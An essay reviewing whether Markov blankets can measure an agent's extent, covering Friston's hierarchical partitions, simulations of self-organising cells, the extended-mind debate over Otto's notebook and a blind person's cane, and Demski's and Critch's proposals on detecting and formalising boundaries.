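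Friston acknowledges that removing the internal states is safe only if their departures from the average die away quickly. This may be true of a molecule, but it is much less plausible for people. In Friston's illustration, an observer of a whole city sees the daily flow of commuters but not the workings of each commuter's brain. Two commuters at a bus stop may look alike even though one is going home and the other is going to resign from her job. The procedure gives both the same average internal state and treats the rest as noise that quickly fades, although an intention can last all afternoon. Friston suggests that one could refine the average by considering how the blanket is moving as well as its present state, but that would help only where recent movements reveal the plan. The omission matters for a measure of the self because memories and plans are what extend a cognitive light cone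 through time.

Summarising a blanket's variables can also produce something that is no longer a blanket. Suppose a blanket has two independent variables, each with a variance of one. The inside and the outside each equal the difference between these variables plus their own separate noise, also with a variance of one. If we know both blanket variables, the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. But if we keep only their average, the inside and the outside still have a correlation of 2/3, the same as when we know nothing about the blanket. This is because the average contains no information about the difference, which is all that connects the inside and the outside. We therefore have to check at every level whether the summaries still screen off the inside from the outside.

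### Simulated cells that build a blanket

Friston's procedure finds levels in a system that already exists. In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) used two simulations to study the separate question of whether parts with blankets would arrange themselves into a larger whole with a blanket.

In the first, they placed 16 identical cells on a plane. Each cell could move around and release chemical signals that weakened with distance. It could sense its own signals and the total of what reached it from the other 15. From this it inferred whether it was an internal, active or sensory member of the group, and it moved and released signals so as to reduce the mismatch between what it sensed and what it expected to sense. Palacios and colleagues gave every cell the same expectations in advance:

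| Role in the group | Signal the cell expects to release | Signals it expects from other cells |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | internal | internal and active |
| Active | active | internal, active and sensory |
| Sensory | sensory | active and sensory |

The only contact missing from the table is the one between internal and sensory cells, so the cells' expectations included the pattern of a blanket from the start. The cells had no information about where to go, which role to take or how many cells should take each role. They settled into a disc with one internal cell in the centre, a ring of active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. Different random starting positions led to the same arrangement, but small changes to signal range or cell mobility altered it, sometimes producing more than one internal cell.

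The second simulation represented 256 cells in 16 groups. To save computation, Palacios and colleagues simulated the individual cells of only one group and assumed that the other 15 groups behaved the same way on average. Each cell now had two sets of expectations, one about its role within its group and one about its group's role among the groups. The group's role was the average of what its 16 cells inferred. The cells started to take on distinct roles within their group after the first time step, but they took much longer to agree on the group's role, and some remained uncertain until the end. The fully simulated group became an active member of the larger arrangement.

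These results show that cells with the right expectations can build blankets at two levels. Because the cells expected the higher-level blanket from the start, the results don't show that blankets at one level lead to a blanket at the next. Palacios and colleagues attribute such expectations to natural selection, and they state that not every system of connected parts will organise itself into a hierarchy.

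It is also unclear how well the ring of active cells screens off the centre. Palacios and colleagues infer the independence from the limited range of the signals, but in their equations a signal falls to 37% of its strength at one unit of distance and is still at 14% at two units, so the outermost cells sense a little of what the centre releases. The simulated world also contains nothing beyond these outermost cells, so the finished blanket has no environment to separate the centre from.

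### One brain at four scales

In *Parcels and particles*, Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021) applied the procedure to recordings from a human brain. One volunteer watched moving dots in a scanner and was sometimes told to look for changes in their speed. The scanner recorded an image of the whole brain every 3.22 seconds, using blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Friston and colleagues reduced 360 of these images to 1,024 small patches of tissue, described each patch by one number, and estimated how strongly the patches influenced one another.

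Blankets depend on missing connections, and some of the connections were missing by assumption. Friston and colleagues ruled out influences over more than 32 millimetres, treating matching spots in the two hemispheres as neighbours. They then removed nearly 60% of the estimated connections because the data did not justify the extra complexity. They grouped the 1,024 patches with one internal state per particle, applied the procedure again to the results, and obtained the following levels:

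| Level | Particles | Approximate anatomical match | Typical time for a disturbance to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | patches a few millimetres across | about 1 second |
| 2 | 57 | areas with distinct cell structure | up to about 10 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | lobes | 5 to 10 seconds |
| 4 | 1 | the whole brain | about 10 seconds |

From one level to the next, the particles became on average 2.13 times as wide and 2.37 times as slow, so time grew as the 1.14th power of size. Friston and colleagues extend this rule well beyond the brain. At a width of 15.5 metres it gives 3.22 hours, which they compare to a dinner party, and at 310 metres it gives about four days, the length of a scientific conference, though they advise readers not to take the conference example too seriously.

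The slowing is built into the procedure, which keeps only the slow patterns. The exact rate of slowing comes from the data, but only from one person doing one task. The anatomical match is more encouraging because the procedure did not use the locations of the lobes, although its limit on the length of connections favours compact regions of some kind.

The top level also fits badly with the idea that the largest blanket has the largest goals. The single particle there has eight internal states and 24 sensory states, but no active ones. Its blanket encloses more of the brain than any other in the hierarchy, but in the theory's terms it cannot act on anything, probably because the recordings contain nothing outside the brain for it to act on. *Markov blankets in the brain* (Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues, 2021) also applies the partition at several scales, from single neurons to networks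 that span the brain, and uses it to argue against describing the brain at only one level. This use of the partition does not require the larger units to have goals.

### Too many groupings

Friston and colleagues originally hoped to create a practical method for dividing the brain into regions, but abandoned that aim partly because they could not resolve whether the division was unique. They say any system of connected parts allows a "vast number" of such partitions. Starting from a different internal state, allowing more internal states per particle, or changing the cut-off between slow and fast patterns produces different particles. They call their starting rule sensible but somewhat arbitrary.

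The number of possible blankets grows quickly with the number of cells. Suppose the three-variable Gaussian example is extended to a row of ten cells, each of which directly affects only its immediate neighbours. At steady state, the two end cells of any stretch form a blanket that screens off the cells between them from the rest of the row. The row has 35 such blankets, counting only those with at least one cell between the two end cells and at least one beyond them. A row of 100 cells has 4,850.

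Many of these overlap. Cells 3 and 7 form a blanket around cells 4 to 6, while cells 4 and 8 form one around cells 5 to 7. Neither whole contains the other, so we can't rank them by nesting. Cutting the row into separate groups of three avoids the overlap, but then the result depends on where we start. Cells 3 and 4 are in different groups if the first group begins at cell 1, but in the same group if it begins at cell 2. Friston's procedure likewise avoids overlap by assigning each state only once, but we can't learn from this bookkeeping rule which cells belong together.

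Social groups often overlap. A woman may belong to both a family and a company, neither of which contains the other. If each has a blanket, we cannot use nesting to rank her self, the family's self and the company's self from smallest to largest. We could rank them by number of members or floor space, but that ranking would not come from the nesting.

Friston and colleagues consider two ways of dealing with the surplus of partitions. The first is to accept it and study features that stay the same across many partitions, such as the relation between size and speed. The second is to look for the best partition, although they wonder whether that notion is appropriate. The first may work well for research on brain dynamics, but it is of little use for measuring an agent's extent, because each unit's boundary changes from one partition to another.

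*Multiscale integration* accepts that there are many boundaries and that which one matters depends on the investigation. *Answering Schrödinger's question* makes a related point that is more damaging to the use of nesting as a measure. It compares moving between levels to zooming in on a photograph, and says that the underlying system stays the same while the level of description, the measurement or the perspective changes. If so, moving up a level cannot by itself make anything's goals larger. Describing a group of cells more coarsely does not change whether they work towards something as a group.

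### Whether a larger blanket brings a larger goal

Friston's hierarchy ranks particles by size and speed, and he does not claim that agency increases with every level. In his account, noise matters less as systems grow, until they behave like the planets, whose motion classical mechanics describes well. The largest and slowest particles have no goals. The solar system, for example, is at the top of his illustration, several levels above the commuters. He expects self-directed behaviour only at certain scales and treats it separately from the physics of large bodies.

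Slow patterns also fail to match goals because a system that regulates something well corrects deviations quickly. Suppose the three-variable cell above has the goal of keeping its sensory and active states equal. It then regulates the difference between them, but the procedure discards that difference as noise because it fades three times as fast as the average. Similarly, a description that retained only slow changes in the human body would keep gradual drifts in weight and might lose the body's control of its temperature. A defender could fairly reply that the set point itself changes slowly, like the position of a thermostat's dial, so the hierarchy would retain it. But the dial's position is a goal only because a heater corrects the temperature to match it, and the slow description leaves out those corrections.

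Crowds and ecosystems raise the same problem at a larger scale. *An Active Inference Account of Touch and Verbal Communication in Therapy* extends nesting to organisations, societies and nations, and holds that a blanket defines a nation. If people packed into a square respond only to those next to them, the people at the edge may screen off those in the middle from the surrounding streets. The crowd would then have a blanket far larger than that of any member, even though each person may only want to get home. If those in the middle start phoning friends elsewhere, the crowd loses this blanket, although nobody's goals have changed.

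A lake's populations of algae and fish can return to their usual levels after a disturbance, perhaps only because each species eats and breeds as it always does. This recovery may make the lake seem more purposeful than a crowd. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that pendulums, candles and power grids may also have steady-state descriptions. They warn that if we see agency wherever an observer can identify a preferred state, we can no longer distinguish standards that a system generates for itself from those that someone else applies to it.

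*The Markov blankets of life* partly answers this by describing two tendencies in nested systems: the parts integrate into a larger whole, and each part tends to preserve its own individuality. It accepts a blanket around a group only if the group's collective behaviour feeds back on its members in a way that helps sustain the whole. People who merely happen to stand in the same square do not meet this condition. The second simulation by Palacios and colleagues illustrates both tendencies together. The cells of a group all converge on the same role for the group while taking different roles within it, so the larger arrangement constrains them without making them alike.

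The feedback condition rules out many accidental groupings, but a system can meet it without having goals. *The Markov blankets of life* cites the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that can oscillate and form moving waves, as an example of large-scale patterns constraining small parts, but nobody would say that the mixture has a goal. Similarly, the pressure in a dangerously dense crowd can push every person in a direction that none of them chose. The paper also requires an autonomous system to select actions by their expected consequences.

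### Evidence for a goal of the whole

A building can return to the same average temperature after a disturbance without regulating that average. Suppose a building has 16 equal rooms, each with its own thermostat set to 20 degrees. The average temperature is also 20 degrees, and it returns to that value after someone opens all the windows for a while. But if one heater fails and its room cools to 10 degrees, the other thermostats still keep their rooms at 20, so the average drops to about 19.4.

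In a second building, one controller measures the average temperature and adjusts all the heaters to keep it at 20 degrees. When one heater fails, the other 15 rooms warm to about 20.7 degrees, which keeps the average at 20. The two buildings could have identical walls and, on an ordinary day, identical temperatures. But only the second has a goal for the building as a whole, which we can tell because the other heaters compensate when one fails.

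Biologists have found compensation of this sort in newts. Pezzulo and Levin describe the small tubes in a newt's kidney, which in cross-section normally consist of eight to ten cells around a central channel. When researchers produce newts with extra copies of the genome, the cells grow larger and fewer of them form each tube. If the cells are large enough, a single one bends around itself to make the channel. The number of cells, their size and the way they build the tube all change, but the finished structure remains much the same. This consistency is better evidence for a goal above the level of the cell than any count of blankets.

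A system can compensate for a disturbance without having a target. If you squeeze one side of a water balloon, the other side bulges and the volume stays constant, but the balloon is not aiming at a volume. One way to tell the difference is to look for whatever stores the target and change it. When we turn the controller in the second building to 22 degrees, all the rooms warm up until the average reaches 22, and the average then stays there even if a heater fails. A biologist would want to test a tissue the same way, by changing the signal that specifies the anatomy without changing the cells' other abilities, and seeing whether they build and repair the new form.

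Palacios and colleagues suggest that a multicellular organism differs from a culture of cells by having a blanket around the group. Their simulation would be a convenient place to test whether such a blanket comes with a goal. One could delete several outer cells and see whether others change roles and positions to rebuild the ring. Repeating the test with cells that have expectations only about their immediate neighbours would show how much the repair depends on information about the whole group. In real tissue, researchers could run the same kind of test on each of several competing groupings to find out which sets of cells make up for one another's losses.

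## Whether a mind has one boundary or many

Some of the many possible boundaries lie beyond the skin, since we can group a person with her tools just as we can group a cell with its neighbours. Philosophers had argued for some fifteen years about whether such tools are part of her mind before anyone brought Markov blankets into the debate. In an email exchange that frithmind's *under the markov blanket* (2014) reproduces, Friston mentions that the philosopher Jakob Hohwy has just had a paper accepted on "evidential boundaries" and wants to use Markov blankets to bring boundaries "centre stage". The dispute that followed was the first in which people used blankets to define how far a mind extends.

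### Otto's notebook and the blind person's cane

Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis in 1998. Their best-known example is Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, whereas Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so some of Otto's beliefs are in the notebook. They rely on a parity principle, according to which we should call a process outside the head cognitive if we would call it cognitive inside the head.

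Both sides of this debate accept that notebooks affect thinking. A critic can agree that explaining how Otto finds the museum requires mentioning his notebook, but still hold that the notebook only causes his thinking, as sunlight makes a plant grow without being part of the plant. Facchin stresses in *Extended predictive minds* that the extended mind thesis is about what the mind consists of, not how best to study it.

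The cane of a blind person is another familiar example. An experienced user who sweeps a cane along the pavement notices the kerb, not the pressure of the handle on her palm. In a simplified version, the kerb moves the tip, the tip shakes the handle, the handle presses on receptors in the palm, and the receptors send signals to the brain. If neighbours in this chain correlate at 0.9, the kerb and the brain correlate at

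0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

This correlation falls to zero once we know the state of either the receptors in the palm or the tip. The receptors are the blanket between the brain and everything beyond it, and the tip is the blanket between the kerb and a larger system of brain, palm and handle. Screening off therefore gives us no reason to prefer one boundary to the other.

### Hohwy's inner boundary

In *The self-evidencing brain*, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy assumes that all the brain does is reduce the difference between the sensory input it predicts and the input it gets, and asks what this implies about the mind. If you see a footprint in the snow outside your window and conclude that a burglar has been there, the burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. This is reasonable, but if someone suggests that hoaxers made the footprint, you can't answer by citing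 the burglar and need some other evidence.

Hohwy argues that the brain is in this position with all of its sensory input at once, because it cannot get outside itself to collect independent evidence. An "evidentiary boundary" separates its input and hypotheses from the causes of that input, which the brain can only infer. He identifies this boundary with a Markov blanket. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017), he accepts that such a mind could therefore never rule out a demon who produces all its sensations.

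The resulting boundary is narrow. On the input side, it runs through the sense receptors, including those that monitor the muscles and internal organs. On the output side, it runs mainly through the spinal cord, where the brain's predictions about posture meet signals from the muscles. The rest of the body is outside the boundary. Hohwy writes that the state of your own heart is, in principle, as hidden from you as a receding galaxy.

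On this view, Otto's notebook is one more hidden cause, special only because his brain models it as a reliable source and favours plans that involve consulting it. Inga's brain does not need to model her memory as a separate cause of what she senses. Hohwy also objects that if the notebook were part of Otto's mind, it would also be an object which that mind represents. We would then have two overlapping agents, one bounded at the brain and one that includes the notebook.

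The same reasoning puts the boundary of the blind person's mind at the receptors in her palm, muscles and joints, so the cane and most of the hand that holds it are outside. Her impression of feeling the kerb at the cane's tip is consistent with that boundary because, on this account, we perceive the inferred cause of our sensations. Similarly, we see a star as distant without supposing that our eyes extend to it.

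Hohwy recognises that other boundaries can also be drawn inside his own. The cortex processes input in layers, and if we leave out the lowest layer, the rest still predicts the input it receives, so there seems to be a smaller agent within the first, and another within that. He considers choosing the agent according to the behaviour we want to explain, but warns that we might then attribute one agent's properties to another. His more principled rule ranks the candidates by their long-run success at returning to "a limited (but not too small) set of states". He expects the nervous system to rank highest, because smaller agents cannot actively visit enough states and extended agents do not keep their entropy, or average surprise, low over time.

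This rule is hard to apply. Suppose a brain moves among eight equally probable states, so its entropy is 3 bits. Adding a cane that is in use half the time, whatever the brain is doing, raises the total to 4 bits. Adding such a variable can never lower the total entropy, so the cane cannot improve the score. But if half of the brain has only four equally probable states, its entropy is 2 bits, and it scores better than the complete brain. Only the words "not too small" rule this out, and Hohwy does not specify how small is too small. He grants that giving priority to the nervous system requires further argument.

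In *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, Hohwy keeps the inner boundary but insists that the mind is causally embedded in the world. The mind can access that world only through trial and error behind the senses. This makes the position more plausible than the image of a sealed brain suggests, but it still depends heavily on treating the limits of the mind as the limits of its evidence.

### Boundaries that move

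Clark replied in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017) that an organism has many blankets and can change them. According to *Multiscale integration*, these blankets extend over time and range in scale from DNA to the organism and its niche. Facchin cites Clark for the idea that a blanket can shift when an organism acquires new ways of sensing and acting. A caterpillar illustrates the "metamorphic minds" of Clark's subtitle. It replaces many of the surfaces through which it senses and moves as it becomes a butterfly, so no fixed list of sensory and active parts could describe it throughout its life.

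Clark had earlier used the example of a baseball fielder who catches a ball without calculating where it will land. The fielder constantly adjusts their run so that the ball appears to follow a straight path. Clark described this as a temporary circuit that includes the agent and the world. Hohwy answers that a brain can follow such a simple rule only because it has already learned a great deal about how balls, wind and its own body behave. Both accounts fit a successful catch, so we cannot use the catch to determine where the boundary is.

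Clark's view suggests that the boundary of the blind person's mind is at the tip of her cane while she walks and returns to her skin when she folds the cane and sits down. Folding the cane does change the statistics, because the tip stops carrying information about the street to her palm. Unfolding it restores the chain and both its blankets, one at the palm and one at the tip. This explains how the outer boundary can come and go, but we still need a reason to call it the boundary of her mind while it is there.

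### Tools an agent relies on

In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2021) agree with Hohwy that a Markov blanket bounds the mind, but argue that it sometimes includes items in the environment. By their criterion, which Facchin quotes, an external resource is part of an agent's mind when it is poised to take part in the active inference that keeps surprise low over time.

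The Brains Blog's *The Markov Blanketed Mind* presents Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's argument with the example of a spider. The spider maintains its web, and the web extends the surface through which it detects prey, so they place the blanket around spider and web together. They treat Otto's notebook the same way. Otto keeps it up to date and depends on it to make the world match his expectations, for example by finding the museum where he expects it to be.

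A blind person's everyday cane meets this criterion, so the mind's boundary is at the cane's tip, but a stick that a sighted person picks up during a power cut does not, because one night's use is not a lasting part of how that person copes. The everyday cane presumably stays part of the mind while it leans by the door, because it is still ready for use, whereas on Clark's view it does not.

Facchin points out that Hohwy reaches the opposite conclusion from Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, although they all rely on the same test of long-run success. They may be applying it to different entropies, and the blanket does not determine which one to use. Adding a cane can only increase the entropy of the candidate system's states, but it can reduce the entropy of the person's location by helping her stay where she expects to be. Suppose that without the cane she would end up equally often at any of four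 street corners. The entropy of her destination would be 2 bits. If she always reaches the right corner with the cane, it is zero.

### A boundary for each question

In *Multiscale integration*, Ramstead and colleagues claim that a system's own dynamics produce all of its boundaries, so investigators don't invent them. They also claim that which boundary is relevant depends on what the investigator chooses to study.

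They also dispute Hohwy's picture of a model enclosed in the brain. In their account, the generative model is a mathematical tool for explaining how an organism's internal states change. The organism embodies its current best guess about the causes of its sensations, rather than the model itself. States that one blanket separates can still belong to a single larger system, because the organism acts as a whole. On this view, the separation Hohwy describes is real at one scale but doesn't settle where cognition happens.

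The relative importance of the brain, body and environment still depends on the task. Ramstead and colleagues suggest that mental arithmetic relies mainly on internal states, walking mainly on the body, and driving mainly on the surroundings. They also argue that people build environments that reduce their uncertainty. For example, textured paving at a road crossing saves a blind person from having to work out where the pavement ends.

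On the instrumentalist view, a neuroscientist studying how a woman's brain responds to taps on the handle of her cane would draw the boundary of her mind at her receptors. A physiotherapist interested in her balance might draw it at her skin. Someone studying how she detects kerbs would draw it at the tip of the cane, and a town planner might include the paving as well. All four could be right about their own questions, but we could no longer expect a single answer to whether the cane is part of her mind.

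### Facchin's objections and the best reply

Facchin believes that minds can extend, and he grants for the sake of argument that blankets are real boundaries. But he argues that blankets neither determine whether minds extend nor help us find out. If the relevant blanket is the boundary of the organism, then tools are outside the mind by assumption. If there are many blankets, we need a way to choose the one around the mind, and that choice settles the question. Our explanatory interests cannot identify the right blanket, because studying only the hippocampus does not make it the whole mind. The objection is strong if Ramstead and colleagues mean to say what a mind consists of, but weaker if they only mean to say which system to study.

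Facchin also argues that using blankets to identify systems is circular. Pearl's definition gives the blanket of a variable we have already chosen, so we must decide what is inside before we can find the boundary. A defender can answer this by starting from the connections among all the variables and searching for groups, as Friston and colleagues did with the brain recordings. Facchin acknowledges that this newer method may not require a system chosen in advance. It avoids the circularity, but it produces many candidates, so we still have to choose among them.

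The long-run criterion also seems to count the wrong things as part of the mind. Clothes appear to qualify because they help keep our body temperature near 36.6 degrees, day after day. To answer the objection that we keep changing them, Facchin imagines people who wear one indestructible outfit for life, and adds that most of us keep the same liver, which also helps regulate temperature. Neither the outfit nor the liver seems to be part of our thinking.

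The criterion can also exclude the wrong things. In another of Facchin's examples, surgeons remove part of a child's brain, and she recovers and lives a long life. The removed tissue contributed nothing for most of her life, but it was surely part of her mind while it worked. Healthy brains also lose many synapses during childhood. We don't require brain tissue to contribute over the long run to count as part of a mind, so the parity principle implies that we shouldn't require this of a notebook either.

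A defender could require each part to do something with information during a task. Facchin uses this undemanding standard to exclude clothes. The cane would pass, because the handle's movements carry information about what the tip has touched. Facchin regards any such addition as an admission of defeat, since it corrects the results of the original criterion. He is right that the added condition, not the blanket, would then explain why the cane counts and the clothes do not.

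Facchin's last objection is that blankets make the extended mind thesis false by definition. If "internal" means inside the blanket, and the mind is whatever the blanket encloses, then every part of the mind is internal, including Otto's notebook. Facchin notes that Hohwy's definition even makes Clark an internalist. We can easily avoid this problem by using "external" to mean outside the skin, since we can locate the skin without a blanket. The definitions then no longer settle whether the mind's blanket extends beyond the skin.

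The best reply to Facchin is to use the Markov blanket only to test whether the supposed interface of a system, already proposed for a particular task, is complete. Suppose the blind person also listens to the echoes of her taps from nearby walls. The tip of the cane then fails to screen her off from the street, because sound also reaches her through her ears. To treat her and her cane as one system, we have to add her ears to its blanket. This test is some help in deciding where a boundary could be, and Facchin leaves room for it by presenting his arguments as a challenge rather than a proof. But it can't always single out one boundary, because once we add the ears, the boundary at her palm and the one at the cane's tip can both pass.

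### Extent relative to a level and a task

If Ramstead and colleagues are right, how far an agent extends depends on the question we are asking. The table gives the rough distance from one blind person's chest forwards to each boundary as she walks.

| Question | Foremost part of the boundary | Distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| How does her brain register a tap? | receptors in her palm | 0.4 metres |
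| How does she detect a kerb? | tip of her cane | 1.2 metres |
| How does she follow a marked route? | far end of the textured paving | 5 metres |

These differences do not by themselves invalidate the measure. Speed also has no numerical value until we choose what to measure it against. A passenger sitting on a train is motionless relative to the seat but may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Everyone who chooses the same reference gets the same speed, and we know how to convert between references, so speed is not a matter of opinion.

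Extent could have a similar status if specifying a level and a task left only one acceptable boundary, but so far it doesn't. Hohwy asks which system keeps surprise low in the long run, as do Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, yet one answer puts the boundary at 0.4 metres and the other at 1.2. No rule converts the first distance into the second. The task "detecting a kerb" is also too vague to settle the matter, since it could mean something the brain does with signals from the palm or something the walker does with a cane.

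Investigators would therefore have to specify the performance they want to explain and what makes something part of the system that produces it. Facchin mentions mutual manipulability as one option, which requires that changing the part affects the performance and changing the performance affects the part. Damaging the cane makes the blind person worse at finding kerbs, and when she starts looking for a kerb, the cane moves. Moving the kerb also affects what she detects, but her decision to look for it does not move the kerb. This gives us a reason to include the cane and leave out the kerb. Facchin observes that anyone who uses this test no longer needs a blanket to draw the boundary, although they could still use one to check that the resulting system has no missing inputs.

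The measure is therefore well defined relative to a task, provided that investigators choose the task and the test before they know which boundary they will get. But because the boundary varies with the task, the blanket does not give the self a single size. A study could find that one person's boundary for detecting kerbs is 30 centimetres farther out than another's because her cane is longer, but this would not mean that she has a larger self.

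## Finding the blanket of something that moves and changes its parts

A researcher needs a way to locate boundaries in data before reporting that one person's boundary lies 30 centimetres farther out than another's. But researchers who use the free energy principle usually assume that a blanket exists and specify its position in advance, as Beck and Ramstead point out in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). Friston's 2013 paper was an early attempt to find a blanket instead, and much of the later literature builds on it.

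### A blanket in a simulated soup

Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles that move on a plane like large molecules in a liquid. Each particle also has three electrochemical states, which fluctuate chaotically and respond to the average state of all particles within one unit of distance. Particles that come very close repel each other strongly, while a weaker force attracts particles whose electrochemical states are synchronised. Friction slows all the particles, and a pull towards the centre keeps them together. Friston picked a third of the particles at random and stopped them from affecting the others electrochemically, although the others could still affect them.

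Some settings produced something like a gas or a crystal. With most settings, the particles first flew apart, then fell back and formed a restless cluster after about 1,000 seconds of simulated time. Friston ran the simulation for 2,048 seconds and then looked for a blanket:

1. Make a table of all the particles, and mark each case in which one affected another electrochemically at any moment in the last 256 seconds.
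2. Use the table to find each particle's parents, children and children's other parents, as Pearl's rule requires.
3. Score each particle by how strongly it belongs to the most densely connected cluster, and declare the eight with the highest scores internal.
4. Put every other particle that Pearl's rule links to these eight into the blanket, and call the rest external.
5. Call a blanket particle sensory if any external particle affects it, and active if none does.

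This left 82 external particles, so the blanket contained 38. The internal particles lay close together, with the active ones around them and the sensory ones farther out. Friston compares this arrangement to a cell whose internal skeleton supports the receptors in its membrane.

A row of seven particles, each affecting only its immediate neighbours, shows how much of this comes from the procedure. Particle 4, in the middle, gets the highest score. If we allow only one internal particle, its blanket consists of its neighbours, 3 and 5, and the other particles that affect those neighbours, 2 and 6. Particles 1 and 7 are external. They affect 2 and 6, which are therefore sensory, while 3 and 5 are active. The row thus has the same layers as Friston's cell, although nothing in it has organised itself. If we allow three internal particles, the blanket takes in the other four and nothing external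 remains.

Friston made several choices that affect where the blanket is:

| Choice | What Friston chose | Effect of choosing differently |
|---|---|---|
| Influences that count | electrochemical only | including pushes and pulls could add links |
| Period | any contact in the last 256 seconds | a longer period could link particles that have since separated |
| Silent particles | a random third | silencing more would remove links |
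| Starting cluster | the most densely connected | another cluster would have another blanket |
| Size of the interior | eight particles | a larger interior would usually push the blanket outwards |

Bruineberg and colleagues ask why Friston left the mechanical forces out of the table, since they also transmit influence, and describe the choice of eight internal particles as mostly arbitrary. They add that it is unclear whether the soup had reached a steady state when the simulation stopped. Friston conjectures that, of the many blankets a system can have, those with the lowest entropy might identify living things, but he notes that a petrified stone also has low entropy.

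Friston also checked whether the group he had found behaved like a unit. Activity in the internal particles predicted the movements of five of the 82 external particles better than the best result he got after reversing the external movements in time, which destroys any real connection. The best-predicted particle was the farthest from the interior, so the internal particles carried information about movements well beyond the blanket. Friston then stopped the internal, active or sensory particles from affecting their neighbours electrochemically. In each case the arrangement fell apart within 512 seconds, whereas the intact group kept its shape. This is good evidence that electrochemical exchange holds the cluster together. To show that the blanket played a special part, one would also have to silence equally large groups that straddle its borders.

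### Why a fixed set of variables cannot follow a body

Friston's procedure gives each particle a single role for the whole 256 seconds. That is reasonable for a settled cluster, but animals travel and replace their matter. If the variables describe particular molecules, water changes from external to internal when a dog drinks it. If they describe particular places, a boundary drawn around the dog in the kitchen stays there when the dog leaves.

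Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, turned this difficulty into a general objection, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Both work on the theory of agents for AI safety. The argument runs as follows:

1. A Markov blanket is a set of variables in a model of the world, such as the contents of each place at each time.
2. Whether the set screens off the inside from the outside depends on the probabilities in the model, before anyone observes what happens.
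3. An agent's movements depend on events around it, so those probabilities do not fix where it will be.
4. Therefore no fixed set of places and times contains the whole agent and nothing else.

A beetle that moves one square left or right every second, depending on which side a light flashes, could be on any of 11 squares after ten seconds. A region that is certain to contain the beetle must include all 11, even though ten of them will be empty.

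Demski argues that waiting to see where the beetle ends up, then drawing the blanket around that square, misunderstands conditional independence. Once we know the value of every variable, learning one of them again tells us nothing about any other, so every set of variables counts as a blanket. Building a model with a variable for the beetle itself, wherever it is, avoids this problem, but it requires having already picked out the beetle, so a blanket is no longer needed to find it.

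### The replies to Demski

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that Demski had defined blankets too narrowly. A blanket's variables can be any quantities calculated from the model's original variables, such as the temperature of the beetle's shell or the brightness at its eyes. These quantities exist wherever the beetle goes, and they might screen off its interior from everything else.

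Wentworth anticipated the objection that we must already know where the agent is to calculate such quantities. Demski thought this conceded too much, because somebody could know that shell temperature and brightness form a blanket without knowing where the shell is. Demski then marked the original post "no longer endorsed", explaining that the argument had needlessly assumed a neat relation between the blanket and the underlying causal model.

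The reply refutes the claim that moving agents cannot have blankets, but it makes the blankets much harder to find. There are 2,048 ways to choose a set of squares from the 11. If each square is either empty or occupied, there are also 2,048 possible arrangements, and a calculated yes-or-no quantity can assign either answer to each arrangement. So there are 2 to the power of 2,048 such quantities, a number with 617 digits. A practical method can consider only a tiny fraction of them.

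Demski also pointed out that an arbitrary calculated quantity may have no clear place in a chain of causes. We could then know that a set of quantities screens off the inside from the outside without knowing which are inputs and which are outputs. This matters for measuring agents, because how far an agent's control reaches depends on what its outputs do.

### A boundary over time, with a measure of leakage

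In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch defines a boundary that keeps inputs and outputs separate and can be imperfect. Critch divides the complete state of the world at each moment into the same four parts as Friston, calling the internal part the "viscera" and the sensory part the "passive boundary". The parts are features of the world and need not occupy separate regions of space, so an agent can move without changing the division.

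Two quantities measure how much the boundary leaks from one moment to the next:

infiltration = I(next internal and active states; external state | internal, active and sensory states)

exfiltration = I(next sensory and external states; internal state | external, active and sensory states)

Infiltration is the information that reaches the inside without passing through the senses, and exfiltration is the information that gets out without passing through the agent's actions. The boundary is perfect if both are zero at every moment.

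Suppose a cell's sensory state and a nearby external state are independent coin flips. On 90% of steps, the cell's next internal state copies the sensory state. On the other 10%, it copies the external state directly, as if a molecule had slipped through the membrane. Infiltration, the information that bypasses the boundary, is then about 0.036 nats per step, compared with 0.495 nats that arrive through the sensory state.

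A single figure for a whole lifetime has to combine the values from every step, and Critch leaves open whether to average them or take the maximum. If the membrane leaks in this way on only one step in a thousand, the average falls to 0.000036 nats while the maximum remains 0.036. A single bullet wound would barely change the average, whereas the maximum could be the same for one injury as for a hundred.

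Critch adds that a living system must make decisions that preserve its boundary and its ability to go on making decisions. Here, a decision rule predicts the system's next internal and active states from its present internal, active and sensory states. If the rule predicts perfectly, there can be no infiltration, because nothing outside the system could improve the prediction. The rule's error measures how well the rule describes the organism, not how wisely the organism chooses.

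Critch wanted the definition for AI safety and lists eight problems that a better account of boundaries might help with. They include confining an AI system to limited output channels, designing one that accepts correction, and preventing unwanted side effects. The broader hope is that AI systems could learn to respect the boundaries of people and of humanity as a whole. Critch suspects that different agents could agree on such a norm more easily than on most preferences, because information and causation mean the same to all of them. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a summary of the proposal, defines a violation as infiltration across a human's blanket. It gives murder and mind control as examples of harms that AI systems could avoid by respecting boundaries.

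Infiltration alone would be a poor measure of harm. A surgeon bypasses a patient's senses, but with the patient's consent. Critch handles such cases by allowing crossings that accord with an organism's own decision rule, as when two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA. Fraud is harder to handle, because a swindler can take someone's savings using only words. A commenter on the summary objects that knowing an attacker can get in only by the expected route helps little. Requiring a system to keep its ability to make decisions would rule out manipulation that destroys this ability, but not fraud that leaves it intact.

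Critch also takes the division into four parts as given, so the definition gives a score for a proposed boundary but no way to find one. The summary suggests that an AI system might find human boundaries by working out the causal structure of its surroundings. It cites a DeepMind (2022) method that identifies agents without using a Markov blanket, by checking whether a system adapts when the effects of its actions change.

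### Labels that move

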